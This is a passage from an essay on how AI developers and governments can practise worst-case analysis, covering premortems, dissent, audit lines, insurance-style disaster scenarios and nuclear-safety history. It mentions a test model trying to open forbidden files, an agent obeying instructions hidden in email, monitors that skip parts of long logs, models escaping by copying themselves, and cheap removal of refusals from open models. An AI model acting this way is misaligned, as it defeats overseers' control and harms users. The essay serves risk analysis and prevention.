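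In Weick and Sutcliffe's best-known example, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson lost a tool on the flight deck and reported it. A loose tool can wreck a jet engine, so officers sent airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day the sailor received a commendation at a ceremony on deck.

An AI company could treat its own small failures this way. Suppose a model in testing tries to open a file outside the folder it is allowed to use, and the computer blocks it. Since no harm was done, an engineer with a deadline might just close the log. At a company preoccupied with failure, she would report the attempt, and someone would ask what else the model had tried and what would have happened if the permissions had been wrong.

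It is hard to say how much of the safety came from the habits, because the researchers mostly studied organisations with good records, without comparing them with similar organisations that had bad ones. Some of the good records may also have been partly luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan documented a series of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, under a system many people had considered very reliable.

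A carrier's crew also launches and lands aircraft many times a day, so it soon learns which small failures matter. A company that releases a few frontier models a year, each different from the last, learns much more slowly. It can copy the crew's attitude to small failures that have happened, but its staff have to imagine catastrophes that haven't happened yet.

### A premortem on one release

Imagine a company that plans to release a model able to run programs, read email and work for up to a day without asking its user for approval. Three weeks before the release, ten people meet. They include the engineers who trained the model and built its monitoring, someone from customer support, a security specialist, and the executive who can delay the release. They follow the five steps of Klein's method, as Collins sets them out:

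1. The project manager explains the plan, including who will get the model and which safeguards will be on.
2. The leader announces that the release has failed spectacularly. It is six months later, an agent running on the model has shut down the computers of forty hospitals, and patients have died.
3. Everyone silently writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, particularly those they would normally leave out to be polite.
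4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going round until they have recorded them all.
5. The project manager goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

In the third step, the engineer who built the monitoring writes that it skips the middle of very long logs. The person from customer support writes that customers find the approval messages annoying and tell one another how to turn them off. The security specialist thinks an attacker hid instructions in an email and the agent followed them. Someone who trained the model writes that the longest test lasted an hour.

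In an ordinary planning meeting, any of these remarks might sound like an attack on a colleague's work. Here the leader has already said the plan failed, so anyone who names a fault is just answering the question. Because everyone writes before anyone speaks, junior staff can't simply agree with their managers.

The team can repair the monitoring in a week. It also decides that the agent will need approval to change anything on a hospital's computers, whatever settings the customer chooses. But nobody knows how the model behaves after the first hour, and they can't settle it by discussion. So the executive releases the model with a one-hour limit, and writes down that she will lift it only when someone has tested full-day runs. The team gives each remaining item an owner and a date, and will return to the list before it offers the model to more customers.

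Klein's method by itself ends with the project manager, who may be the person most eager to release on time. To make the exercise part of a standing practice, a company has to add the executive's decision, the owners and the return date.

### What the experiments found

The common claim that a premortem makes a team 30 percent better at foreseeing problems goes back to Klein's 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article, "Performing a Project Premortem". Klein wrote that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington had shown in 1989 that people become 30 percent better able to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" when they imagine that the outcome has already happened.

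As Collins points out, Mitchell and her colleagues found only that people gave about 30 percent more reasons for an event when they imagined it had certainly happened than when they considered that it might happen. They did not assess whether the reasons were any good, so their results don't support the word "correctly".

Klein tested the premortem itself in 2010 with Beth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins. They gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak and assigned each to one of five conditions. Some imagined that the plan had failed, while others listed its pros and cons or only its cons. The premortem reduced the students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students went on to suggest solutions, confidence also rose most in the premortem group.

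Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and the experiment couldn't show whether they were. The later rise in confidence might even be a bad sign, because a team that has imagined a disaster and written down some remedies may feel safer than it is, especially if it then does as little about them as the game developers did.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, got a similar result with 53 students and a more modest plan, which was to change their email passwords within five days of a security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined that it had succeeded or did an unrelated task. The effect was about 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large. In a test with another 43 students, there was no significant difference between doing the premortem alone and doing it in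 groups. A sample that small could easily miss a real difference, but the result gives a busy company some reason to start by having people write their answers alone.

Only one of these experiments measured the quality of what people found. David Gallop and his colleagues (2016) recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, put them in teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team got the same problem, based on a real project. A navy wanted to add a proximity fuse, which sets off the explosive near the target, to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. The teams had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

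A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. According to Collins, the premortem teams found significantly more risks that were both original and plausible, and proposed better changes. They were also better at spotting the hard-to-predict, potentially catastrophic risks that people on the real project had missed. This is encouraging for worst-case analysis, but 101 people in teams of that size make only about twenty teams, roughly ten per technique. The torpedo's designers also worked with fairly well-understood physics, while AI developers often can't explain why their models behave as they do.

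Premortems can introduce bias. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports a series of studies in which the exercise made people less overconfident but more inclined to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. An AI team might list skilled hackers and reckless customers but leave out its own rushed testing. A leader could ask everyone to name at least one cause the team could have prevented, though Gandhi's results don't show whether this would work.

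The longest record comes from the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina. EFCOG, a group of US Department of Energy contractors, reviewed 39 premortems that project teams there had held over almost eight years. The reviewers concluded that the technique had "greatly enhanced" the teams' ability to identify risks. This evidence comes from real projects, but it is the practitioners' own assessment, not a controlled experiment. Nobody has shown that premortems prevent disasters at nuclear sites or AI companies.

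### Assigned and sincere dissent

A company could instead appoint someone to argue against each release. In a 1990 meta-analysis, the management scholar Charles Schwenk statistically combined the results of experiments on such devil's advocates. People generally made better decisions when they received a plan along with a devil's advocate's criticisms than when they received only an expert's recommendation. Schwenk did not find that dialectical inquiry, in which someone argues for a complete alternative plan, was clearly better than an expert's recommendation alone. Most of the experiments took place in laboratories, often with students who had no stake in the decision.

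In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested their suspicion that people respond differently to a critic who is only playing a part. They compared the effect of a sincere dissenter with that of three versions of an assigned devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter led other people to think of more solutions, and more creative ones, than any of the three did. In related work, the researchers found that an assigned advocate could prompt people to think up new arguments for what they already believed.

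The two sets of findings are compatible, because Schwenk compared assigned criticism with no criticism, while Nemeth compared it with sincere dissent. A company whose staff take turns arguing the pessimistic case is probably better off than one that hears no objections. But it would do better to find the engineer who really thinks the release is a mistake and make sure she can say so without damaging her career. She may be hard to find, since people with doubts have good reasons to keep quiet.

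A premortem may help with this because everyone has to explain an imagined failure, so someone with sincere doubts can express them without standing out. That is a reasonable guess from how the exercise works, but neither Schwenk nor Nemeth tested it.

### A premortem of a terrorist attack

In October 2026 researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center published a premortem of a major terrorist attack carried out with the help of AI. Casper, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette that they took their thresholds for a major attack from frontier AI laws. The thresholds match California's, which are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage. The researchers hoped to help prevent such an attack or, if they failed, to inform the public discussion afterwards well enough to prevent a second or third.

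They expected the attack to be biological, chemical or digital, and the terrorists to use either an open-weight model or a closed-weight one with poor safeguards. A developer that controls all access to its model can remove dangerous research from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor what it does, and cut off users who keep asking about pathogens. Casper thinks a developer who does all this well can make a model very secure against consistent misuse, though not perfectly so.

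Few of these safeguards work on a model that people can download. Retraining it to stop refusing costs a few thousand dollars at most. Casper said that a search of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, turns up about 15,000 that people have altered in this way. He thought there were credible risks of a major attack within months or a year or two, "if not now". He expected that by around Christmas an open model would match the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5, two of the strongest closed models. He was less certain about biological and chemical attacks, because researchers have published less about them and no major incident has occurred.

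These findings are specific enough to act on. They also show a limitation of having companies do premortems only on their own releases. A developer with good safeguards could examine each of its models carefully and never consider this attack, because the attack would start with someone else's model. Somebody outside the companies has to look at the industry as a whole. The Belfer authors could do that, but they had no power to delay anyone's release.

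Starting from one dramatic event also draws attention away from gradual harm. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026) predicts that the effect of AI on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Breaking Defense (2026) describes a possible case in which militants in West Africa obtain a machine gun and use AI to translate its instructions into Bambara, their own language. With the gun they win more fights and capture more weapons, which AI also helps them learn to use. The harm could grow this way even if each step caused far fewer than 50 deaths.

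Something like this may already be happening. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, published by Homeland Security Newswire, draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, who described using AI to operate captured weapons, make deadlier bombs and study failed attacks. The article concludes that these cases have not reached the mass-casualty threshold that AI companies and officials worry about, but that such small gains can add up.

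The same article reports that on 18 November the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, announced that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had produced viable plans for terrorist attacks, including bombings and strikes on the power grid. All four are closed-weight products. According to Casper, AI companies' evaluations had focused mainly on biological, chemical and cyber risks, which may help explain why the companies missed plans for ordinary bombings. A second premortem could have started from a slower failure, in which AI has helped a group double its attacks in two years and none of the attacks made international news.

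### Three lines of defence

When engineers, risk managers and outsiders all contribute, a company has to decide who is responsible for what. Schuett suggests the "three lines of defence", a model that many banks and other large companies use. The first line runs the business and manages the risks it creates, the second helps and challenges the first, and the third checks whether the other two are doing their jobs.

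| Line | Who holds it in an AI company | Their part in worst-case analysis |
|---|---|---|
| First | Research leads and product managers, up to one senior executive | Look for the ways their own system could cause harm, and reduce the risk |
| Second | Risk managers, lawyers and compliance staff | Provide methods and expertise, and question the first line's conclusions |
| Third | Internal auditors | Check independently whether the process works, and report to the board |

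The model fits two of the four marks well, because it makes the people who build the system responsible for its risks and gives each task an owner. Schuett advises against splitting final responsibility between two or more executives, because that can dilute it. For the same reason, he would rather a large technology company expand its existing risk team's duties than create a new team for AI.

He considers the third line, the auditors, especially valuable. Most members of a company's board work part-time and depend on executives for information, so the auditors give them an independent source. But the auditors only report what they find. Unless the board or an executive has agreed to act on their findings, a dangerous release can go ahead even when all three lines work as intended.

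Many companies have adopted the model. Schuett reports that in a 2015 survey covering 166 countries, 75 percent of the internal auditors who knew the model said their organisation used it. But he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence concerns internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. But an audit may make managers feel safer whether or not anything has changed.

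Critics of the model say that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. Involving more engineers in worst-case analysis could help, because a risk manager who hears from ten of them depends less on what the engineers' manager decides to report.

### How the practice decays

A worst-case review can become a ritual in which the team copies answers from the previous release because it knows they will satisfy everyone. A developer can detect this by recording what each review changed. If a year of reviews has changed nothing, either the plans were excellent or people have stopped looking for problems. Schuett suggests that the third line could hire a red team, people who deliberately try to break or misuse a model, to see whether the first two lines have missed any risks. If the red team quickly finds a serious flaw that the engineers did not list, the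 board learns that the reviews missed it. This would test the practice directly, so it would be more convincing than a form certifying that the meeting took place, but there is little evidence on how well it works.

Wide participation can also leave everyone feeling that someone else will act. Schuett quotes a common complaint about the three lines, that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, each participant heard, over an intercom, what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who believed that nobody else could hear it, 85 percent went for help before the voice stopped, compared with 31 percent of those who believed that four others were listening.

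If five people each have a 31 percent chance of acting, independently of one another, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84 percent. That is almost the same as the chance that one person acts when she thinks she is alone. Adding four people did not raise the chance that anyone acted, because each person felt less responsible. The usual remedy is to let many people contribute to the analysis but make one person answerable for each finding. The experiment supports this only indirectly, since strangers in a sudden emergency are not much like colleagues with assigned responsibilities.

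Too many warnings are also a problem, because an executive would learn to skim them. If twenty teams each found as many reasons for failure as the average game team, she would receive about 356 before every release, most of them harmless or improbable. Similarly, hospital bedside monitors sound so often without good reason that nurses can become slow to respond to a real emergency.

Asking engineers to report only what seems serious would shorten the list, but it would also discourage them from mentioning the small, odd failures that Weick and Sutcliffe valued. A company can set a low threshold for recording a concern and a higher one for interrupting the executive. Risk managers would read all 356 concerns, group those with a common cause, and send her the few that meet a rule written in advance, such as any failure that no existing safeguard would stop. Some hospitals have greatly reduced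 alarms by adjusting when monitors sound, although it is less clear that patients have benefited. An AI company should also have someone check a sample of the concerns not sent to the executive.

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke described a more deceptive kind of failure, in which organisations sometimes write detailed plans for disasters that nobody knows how to control. Clarke calls these plans "fantasy documents" because their main effect is to persuade the public, regulators and sometimes the organisation itself that experts have the danger under control. One of his cases is the oil industry's plan for a large spill off Alaska. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground there in 1989, the barge that should have carried the clean-up equipment was out of service, and it took more than half a day to reach the ship.

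Clarke does not think the people who write such plans are usually lying. They have little or no experience of the disaster, so they compare it to something they understand, and the comparison makes them confident in the plan. An AI company might do this when planning for a model that escapes its control. The company knows how to shut down a faulty program on its own computers, and could write as if stopping a model that had copied itself onto other people's computers were the same task on a larger scale.

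The best remedy is to try out as much of the plan as possible. A manager could run an unannounced drill and measure how long the staff take to find and stop every agent running on the company's own machines. If the plan allows ten minutes and they take three hours, the company knows what to fix. A successful drill would be good evidence for that step only. Nobody can rehearse recovering a model from thousands of strangers' computers, so the plan should list the steps no one has tried, and whoever approves the release should have to read that list first.

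## A proposal to separate imagining disasters from estimating them

An engineer who has just imagined her company's model shutting down forty hospitals is badly placed to judge how likely that is, because the story is vivid and she may have built the part that fails in it. Nobody in a premortem asks her for a probability, either. In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues propose that one group write detailed stories about AI disasters and a second group, made up of insurance underwriters, estimate how likely each disaster is and how much it would cost. Underwriters decide what an insurer should charge to cover a risk.

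Daniel Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a great deal about drug regulation. A comparison with medicine shows why he and his co-authors want the stories. When regulators worry that a new drug may damage the liver, doctors already know what liver damage looks like, and the main unknown is how often the drug causes it. Nobody has a full list of the harms advanced AI could cause. Past accidents don't supply one, and people tend to assume that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen, which the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

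### A car bomb in Atlanta

The US government already runs a similar exercise for terrorism. Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but terrorist attacks have produced too few claims for that. In 2002, after the September 11 attacks, Congress created a programme in which the government shares insurers' losses from very large attacks. Every year since 2017, the Treasury has described an imaginary attack and asked insurers what it would cost.

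In the 2024 exercise, a car bomb explodes in downtown Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and scatters radioactive caesium. Treasury officials specified the street corner, the amount of explosive, the wind direction and the neighbourhoods the caesium would reach. Each insurer then calculated the losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers under the policies it actually had in force. It also had to divide those losses among itself, its reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and the government.

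According to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024), the larger American insurers projected losses of about $3.6 billion, and foreign insurers about $0.7 billion. Captive insurers, which companies set up to insure themselves, projected about $5.8 billion, bringing the total to about $10.1 billion. The government would pay roughly $4.5 billion of that at first and recover the money through surcharges on commercial insurance.

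The totals for the last two years come from the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026).

| Exercise | Place of the imagined attack | Projected insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Las Vegas, Nevada | $4.3 billion |
| 2024 | Atlanta, Georgia | $10.1 billion |
| 2025 | Newark, New Jersey | $1.5 billion |
| 2026 | Ashburn, Virginia | $14.6 billion |

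The Ashburn scenario combines a physical attack on data centres with a cyberattack on the cloud services they support. The insurers expected about $12.9 billion of losses from the cyberattack and only about $1.6 billion from damaged property and injured workers. The comparison would have been useful to officials who had thought mainly about protecting the buildings, even if both figures proved quite inaccurate.

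The real cost of such attacks would be higher than the answers suggest, because the Treasury doesn't ask small insurers these questions or ask about liability claims. It also doesn't ask how likely the attacks are.

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) calls on the government to set up an equivalent exercise for AI. It reports that the terrorism programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year, and that at least 90 percent of the relevant insurers respond to the Treasury's requests for data. By one estimate, more than 700 companies took part in 2017. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, has run its own disaster scenarios for decades, but only 57 underwriting firms took part in 2023. The paper argues that participation is higher in the terrorism programme because the government can force insurers to answer.

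### The cycle

*Dark Speculation* sorts catastrophic events into three classes. Observed events have happened. Imagined events have not happened, but someone has described them in enough detail for others to study. The third class contains events nobody has imagined yet, which the paper calls *solus Deus scit*, Latin for "God alone knows".

Events move in only one direction, from unimagined to imagined to observed, because the model assumes that people record everything they imagine and forget nothing. If people simply wait, history will eventually turn unimagined disasters into observed ones. The aim of the proposal is to imagine as many as possible first. It would work like this:

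1. An agency writes one scenario. The agency could be a government office, a non-profit or an insurer.
2. A community of underwriters estimates the probability of the event over a given period, and the loss if it happens.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters watch for real disasters and update their estimates of those.
4. The agency combines the estimates for observed and imagined events into a single estimate of the risk that people can know about so far.
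5. The agency publishes the scenario and the estimates.
6. The agency writes a new scenario, and the cycle repeats.

A scenario has to be a chain of specific events, linked by the actions of people, AI systems or nature. To be useful for prevention, it should include at least one point where a different action would have broken the chain. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 people to it on the New York subway. If the developer had monitored requests to the model, it could have alerted the security services before the terrorist reached a laboratory. A reader can see the value of monitoring without believing any of the scenario's numbers.

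Specific stories make losses easier to estimate, because an underwriter can look up which buildings stand near a street corner in Atlanta, but they make probabilities harder to estimate. A bomb on that corner at that hour on that Tuesday is almost certain never to happen, so an underwriter who took the story literally would put its probability close to zero. She has to know how different an attack could be and still count, such as whether it could happen in Dallas or use a different radioactive material. The Treasury can ignore this problem because it doesn't ask for probabilities, but an AI exercise that followed the paper's design could not. Carpenter and colleagues treat it as an open question which details matter for judging how often such an event would happen.

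### What an analyst misses without speculating

The paper's mathematics come from insurance. Disasters of a given kind arrive at random, at an average rate of λ (lambda) per year. The average loss from each one is ξ (xi), so the expected loss per year is λ × ξ. An analyst who doesn't speculate in any organised way may still notice the risk by herself, and π (pi) is the probability that she does. Compared with the group that speculates, her estimate of the yearly loss is off by

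(π − 1) × λ × ξ

Suppose the underwriters think a certain kind of AI-assisted cyberattack would happen at a rate of 0.02 a year, or once every 50 years on average, and would cost $100 billion each time. They put the expected loss at $2 billion a year. If the other analyst has a 30 percent chance of noticing the risk unaided, the formula gives (0.3 − 1) × 0.02 × $100 billion = −$1.4 billion, which means she underestimates the yearly loss by $1.4 billion on average.

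She also underestimates how much losses vary from year to year. If every such attack cost exactly $100 billion, the underwriters would calculate a standard deviation of about $14 billion in the yearly loss. In the paper's model, hers would be about $8 billion. An insurer that relied on her figures would charge too little and keep too little in reserve.

Most of the benefit comes in the early rounds, because an analyst who takes no part in the exercise may still become more likely to notice a risk over time by reading the news and talking to colleagues. Suppose her chance of noticing it starts at 30 percent, rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 80 percent. On one such curve, the shortfall drops from $1.4 billion in the first round to about $0.5 billion in the fifth, and never goes below $0.4 billion. (The equation printed in the paper doesn't start from the analyst's initial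 chance, so this example uses a corrected version, which one step of the paper's proof also implies.) The exercise adds more when she would have been less likely to notice the risk anyway and when she learns more slowly.

The agency should hold another round as long as the benefits are worth at least the effort of writing the scenario and the money paid for the underwriters' work. The benefits are better estimates, any safeguards the scenario brings to mind, and the value of keeping options open.

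If every dollar of underestimated loss cost society half a cent, perhaps because companies buy too few safeguards, correcting a $1.4 billion shortfall would be worth $7 million. The government spends about that much on the entire terrorism programme in an expensive year. A later round that corrected a shortfall of only $200 million would be worth $1 million. The agency should skip it if it costs more, unless the scenario is likely to suggest a useful safeguard.

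The agency will probably learn less from its tenth story about a car bomb than from its first, so it may reach a point where it should stop working on that kind of disaster. But if AI keeps making new kinds of disaster possible, the agency might never run out of worthwhile scenarios. To apply the rule, it has to guess the value of a scenario that nobody has thought of yet, and Carpenter and colleagues admit that such expectations could easily be unstable. They also point out that closing such an institute could permanently destroy its expertise, a loss their model leaves out.

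### Sceptics and frightening stories

A process for inventing disasters might make people more afraid than they should be, which the paper calls "hyperanxiety". The paper also defines a "red line event" as a disaster with an expected loss so large that a regulator would ban or delay AI.

For example, a regulator might delay any system with an expected loss of more than $5 billion a year. The agency writes a story in which a system causes $1 trillion of damage, and its writers think this could happen about once a century. The expected loss is then $10 billion a year, enough for a delay. The underwriters check each step of the story, find several implausible, and put the rate at once in 2,000 years. The expected loss falls to $0.5 billion a year, so the regulator lets the system go ahead.

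The proposal works only if the underwriters are calmer than the writers. If the story frightens them too, they may inflate the estimate, and the regulator may delay a safe system. An analyst who never speculated would probably not have been frightened or made that mistake. False alarms are more likely in the early rounds, when one bad estimate makes up more of the total.

The paper's argument that sceptical underwriters improve the estimate assumes that the frightening event is close to impossible and that the underwriters' errors get smaller as the imagined disaster gets bigger. But if the disaster would happen about once a century, the same sceptics would be approving a system with an expected loss of $10 billion a year. NASA's managers made a similar mistake when they judged the shuttle to be safer than their engineers did.

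In their 2026 essay, Carpenter and colleagues go further and claim that the discipline of underwriting "would prevent, not encourage, catastrophizing about AI". The Treasury's exercise can't support this claim, because insurers have only had to estimate the losses from its imaginary attacks, never the probability of one. There is therefore no record of whether they assign low probabilities to implausible attacks.

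There are still good reasons to separate the two jobs. A writer may become attached to her story, and an underwriter has no such attachment. Underwriters also have practice at avoiding both overestimates of risk, which lose an insurer customers, and underestimates, which lose it money. That pressure is weaker in an exercise, though, because no one is buying a policy priced on the estimate.

### Can anyone check the estimates?

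The $1.4 billion shortfall is the gap between the analyst's estimate and the underwriters' estimate, and the underwriters could be wrong. If the cyberattack would happen once in 1,000 years, not once in 50, the true expected loss is $0.1 billion a year and the underwriters' $2 billion is twenty times too high. The analyst who didn't speculate arrives at $0.6 billion on average, which is also too high but much closer. By the formula, her estimate is still $1.4 billion too low. The paper rules this case out by assuming that she can't estimate an imagined risk better than the people who speculate.

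Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes in the loss estimates but assume that the mistakes average zero. If a hundred underwriters make independent errors of about $50 billion each, some too high and some too low, their average will be off by only about $5 billion. But if they all use the same faulty model and come out $50 billion too high, their average will also be $50 billion too high.

Having many insurers doesn't remove this worry. In the Treasury's exercise, each insurer estimates the losses on its own policies, and the Treasury adds up the estimates. Including 700 insurers instead of 57 makes the total more complete, but it doesn't provide more estimates of any one insurer's losses. People estimating the probability of an AI disaster would all be guessing at the same number, often after reading the same research.

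The paper acknowledges that, without a real catastrophe, there is "no reality check". Waiting for one takes too long. A decade has about an 82 percent chance of passing without a disaster if one happens every 50 years on average, and about a 98 percent chance if one happens every 500 years. After ten years without a disaster, the underwriters would therefore have very little evidence about which rate was right.

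Loss estimates are easier to test. Underwriters know what it costs to rebuild an office or treat a patient, and the 2026 essay points out that they can reuse what they know about cyberattacks and biological attacks that don't involve AI. Critics may object that an AI disaster could be worldwide, with one failure setting off others. The essay replies that almost any policy for AI would have to grow to that scale, and that nobody can know whether the exercise would work until someone tries it. That justifies a trial, which would show whether insurers can produce estimates but not whether the estimates are right.

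Insurers may not be ready even for smaller AI risks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, from the research organisation GovAI, concludes that existing policies already expose insurers to harm from AI agents, and that insurers have mostly not priced this risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that the government cover catastrophic AI losses that would hit many policyholders at once, because private insurers can't absorb them. The proposal to separate imagining disasters from estimating them assumes more experience than an underwriter who has never priced such a risk can offer.

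Investors could also estimate the chance of a disaster, and unlike underwriters in an exercise, they would have their own money at stake. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* discusses catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but cost investors their money if a specified disaster happens. If investors demanded an extra 3 percent a year to hold a bond that would become worthless after an AI-assisted cyberattack, they would probably think the yearly chance of the attack was below 3 percent.

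Neither investors nor underwriters can put a meaningful price on extinction, because nobody would be left to pay a claim or collect one. The model also requires the average loss to be finite, which excludes the infinite losses in Weitzman's theorem. An agency could avoid these problems by assigning a value to each life. At $10 million each, 8 billion lives would be worth $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million yearly chance of losing them all would be an expected loss of $80 billion a year. At one in a billion, it would be $80 million. The result depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can check, so the design is much better suited to disasters near California's billion-dollar threshold than to extinction.

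If the scenarios are published, terrorists could read them, and an AI system with harmful aims could avoid whatever its overseers had prepared for and do something they had never imagined. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios private, though secrecy has the same drawback here as it does inside a company. They also warn that people who have worked through a hundred scenarios may become overconfident and forget how many disasters they still haven't imagined.

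### Specialists who work to a schedule

The proposal combines the specialist model with many features of a standing practice. Scenario writers and underwriters do the analysis for everyone else, but rules require them to keep repeating it, and everyone knows who is responsible for each step.

The basic cycle falls short of a standing practice because it doesn't require the people who build AI systems to take part, and its findings don't bind anyone. The paper takes no position on how governments should regulate AI, and it presents the estimates as useful under strict rules or hardly any. A developer could therefore learn that its next model carries an expected loss of $2 billion a year and still release it on schedule. A government could give the findings some force by requiring the developer to respond in writing to each relevant scenario before release. An automatic ban would be riskier,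 and the paper warns regulators not to impose the harshest rule just because someone has imagined the end of the world.

Leaving out the builders would also leave out scenarios that depend on inside knowledge, such as one about the contractor who can edit training labels unchecked. Engineers could report such weaknesses to the agency, which could turn them into scenarios. They could also answer the underwriters' factual questions, such as how many safeguards would have to fail. But they shouldn't set the probabilities, because builders can be too optimistic, as the estimates for the shuttle's main engines suggest.

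A yearly exercise is too slow for a company that releases several models a year, but the company could run a smaller version itself. Its engineers would write the stories, and risk managers in another department would estimate them. Premortems can produce hundreds of concerns, and this division of work would let someone other than the author decide which ones deserve an executive's time.

The company could also test its estimators. Before a trial of a new model, it could ask them how often the model will try to open a forbidden file, then count the attempts over the next month. If they are wrong by a factor of ten about a failure that happens every week, the company has little reason to trust their estimates of disasters that have never happened. Accurate estimates of common failures, though, wouldn't prove that they can judge a once-in-a-century disaster.

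## What happened where worst-case analysis was required

Governments have required worst-case analysis in several older fields, but only some of those requirements lasted. This section covers nuclear power, environmental review and chemical plants in the United States, and emergency planning in the United Kingdom.

### Nuclear power

In the late 1940s, a committee of experts advised the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. The committee admitted that it knew little about how badly a reactor could fail, so it proposed keeping people far away. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400*, a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work, gives the formula:

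distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

The formula required a distance of 5 miles for a reactor of 250,000 kilowatts, and would require more than 17 miles for one of 3 million kilowatts. The rule soon proved unworkable even at Hanford, the remote site in Washington state where the government made plutonium.

The AEC relied instead on the "maximum credible accident". A reactor's designers listed the accidents they thought could realistically happen, such as the loss of outside electricity or a break in a large cooling pipe, and designed the plant to withstand them. They could ignore a meteor strike, which was possible but not credible. Engineers judged which accidents were credible without calculating probabilities. If everything else failed, a strong containment building was supposed to keep the radioactivity in.

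In 1957, Congress was deciding who should pay for a reactor accident and asked how bad one could be. The AEC responded with WASH-740, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, which looked at "the worst possible reactor accidents". In the worst of them, a reactor lost its cooling water, and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that this accident was estimated to cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion of property damage. The AEC polled experts about the probability, and some refused to give a figure. It put the chance at about one in a million per reactor per year, but conceded that nobody would ever know the exact number.

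That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped liability for a single accident at $560 million, or 8 percent of the damage estimated in the study. The government would provide most of that money. The study therefore helped settle who would pay, but designers kept planning for credible accidents.

Opponents of nuclear power quoted WASH-740 for years. In 1964 a congressional committee asked for an update, hoping that newer safety systems would lower the estimates. The worst-case estimate instead rose to perhaps 45,000 deaths, because reactors had become larger. The AEC tried to put this figure in context by estimating the probability of a major accident. According to Wellock, one estimate was at most one accident in 500 years of reactor operation, which would still allow two a year among 1,000 reactors. Another method gave odds so low that a reactor running since the time of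 the dinosaurs might have had one accident. The AEC's staff found these estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

In 1966, experts realised that if the core of one of the new, larger reactors melted, it might break through the containment building. The AEC could no longer assume that containment would always work, so it accepted the industry's proposal to make emergency cooling so reliable that a meltdown would not be credible. That decision also gave the AEC a reason not to study meltdowns, and it moved its research from the behaviour of molten cores to tests of the cooling systems.

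People could disagree enormously about what was credible. In a dispute that began in 1969, General Electric put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed at less than one in 400 trillion. The AEC's staff thought shutdown systems failed about once in 1,000 attempts.

### From the worst accident to the likely ones

By 1972 a senator, environmental officials and the courts were pressing the AEC to justify its claim that severe accidents were too unlikely to matter. The AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate the probabilities and consequences of major accidents. Its general manager hoped the new study, WASH-1400, would "bury" WASH-740.

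Rasmussen's team used fault trees, diagrams that show how small failures combine to cause a large one. Suppose a cooling system has two pumps and fails only if both do. If each pump independently fails once in 100 attempts, the system fails once in 10,000. But suppose a maintenance mistake also disables both pumps together once in 1,000 attempts, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The system then fails about 11 times in 10,000, and the second pump provides much less protection than it seemed to.

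The 1974 draft surprised even Rasmussen. It put the chance of a serious core accident at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, about 60 times the one in a million that people had been quoting. It also estimated that most such accidents would do less harm than many people feared. Small pipe breaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed much more to the risk than the huge pipe break that designers had planned for.

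The NRC was less careful in the study's summary, where it claimed that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's methods but concluded that the study understated the uncertainty in its results and that the summary claimed too much. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

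Two months later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, though little radiation escaped. A large pipe break empties a reactor so quickly that automatic pumps have to flood it. At Three Mile Island, a small valve stuck open and the water drained slowly while the pressure was still high, which left much of the response to the operators. Misleading instrument readings led them to turn off pumps that the reactor needed.

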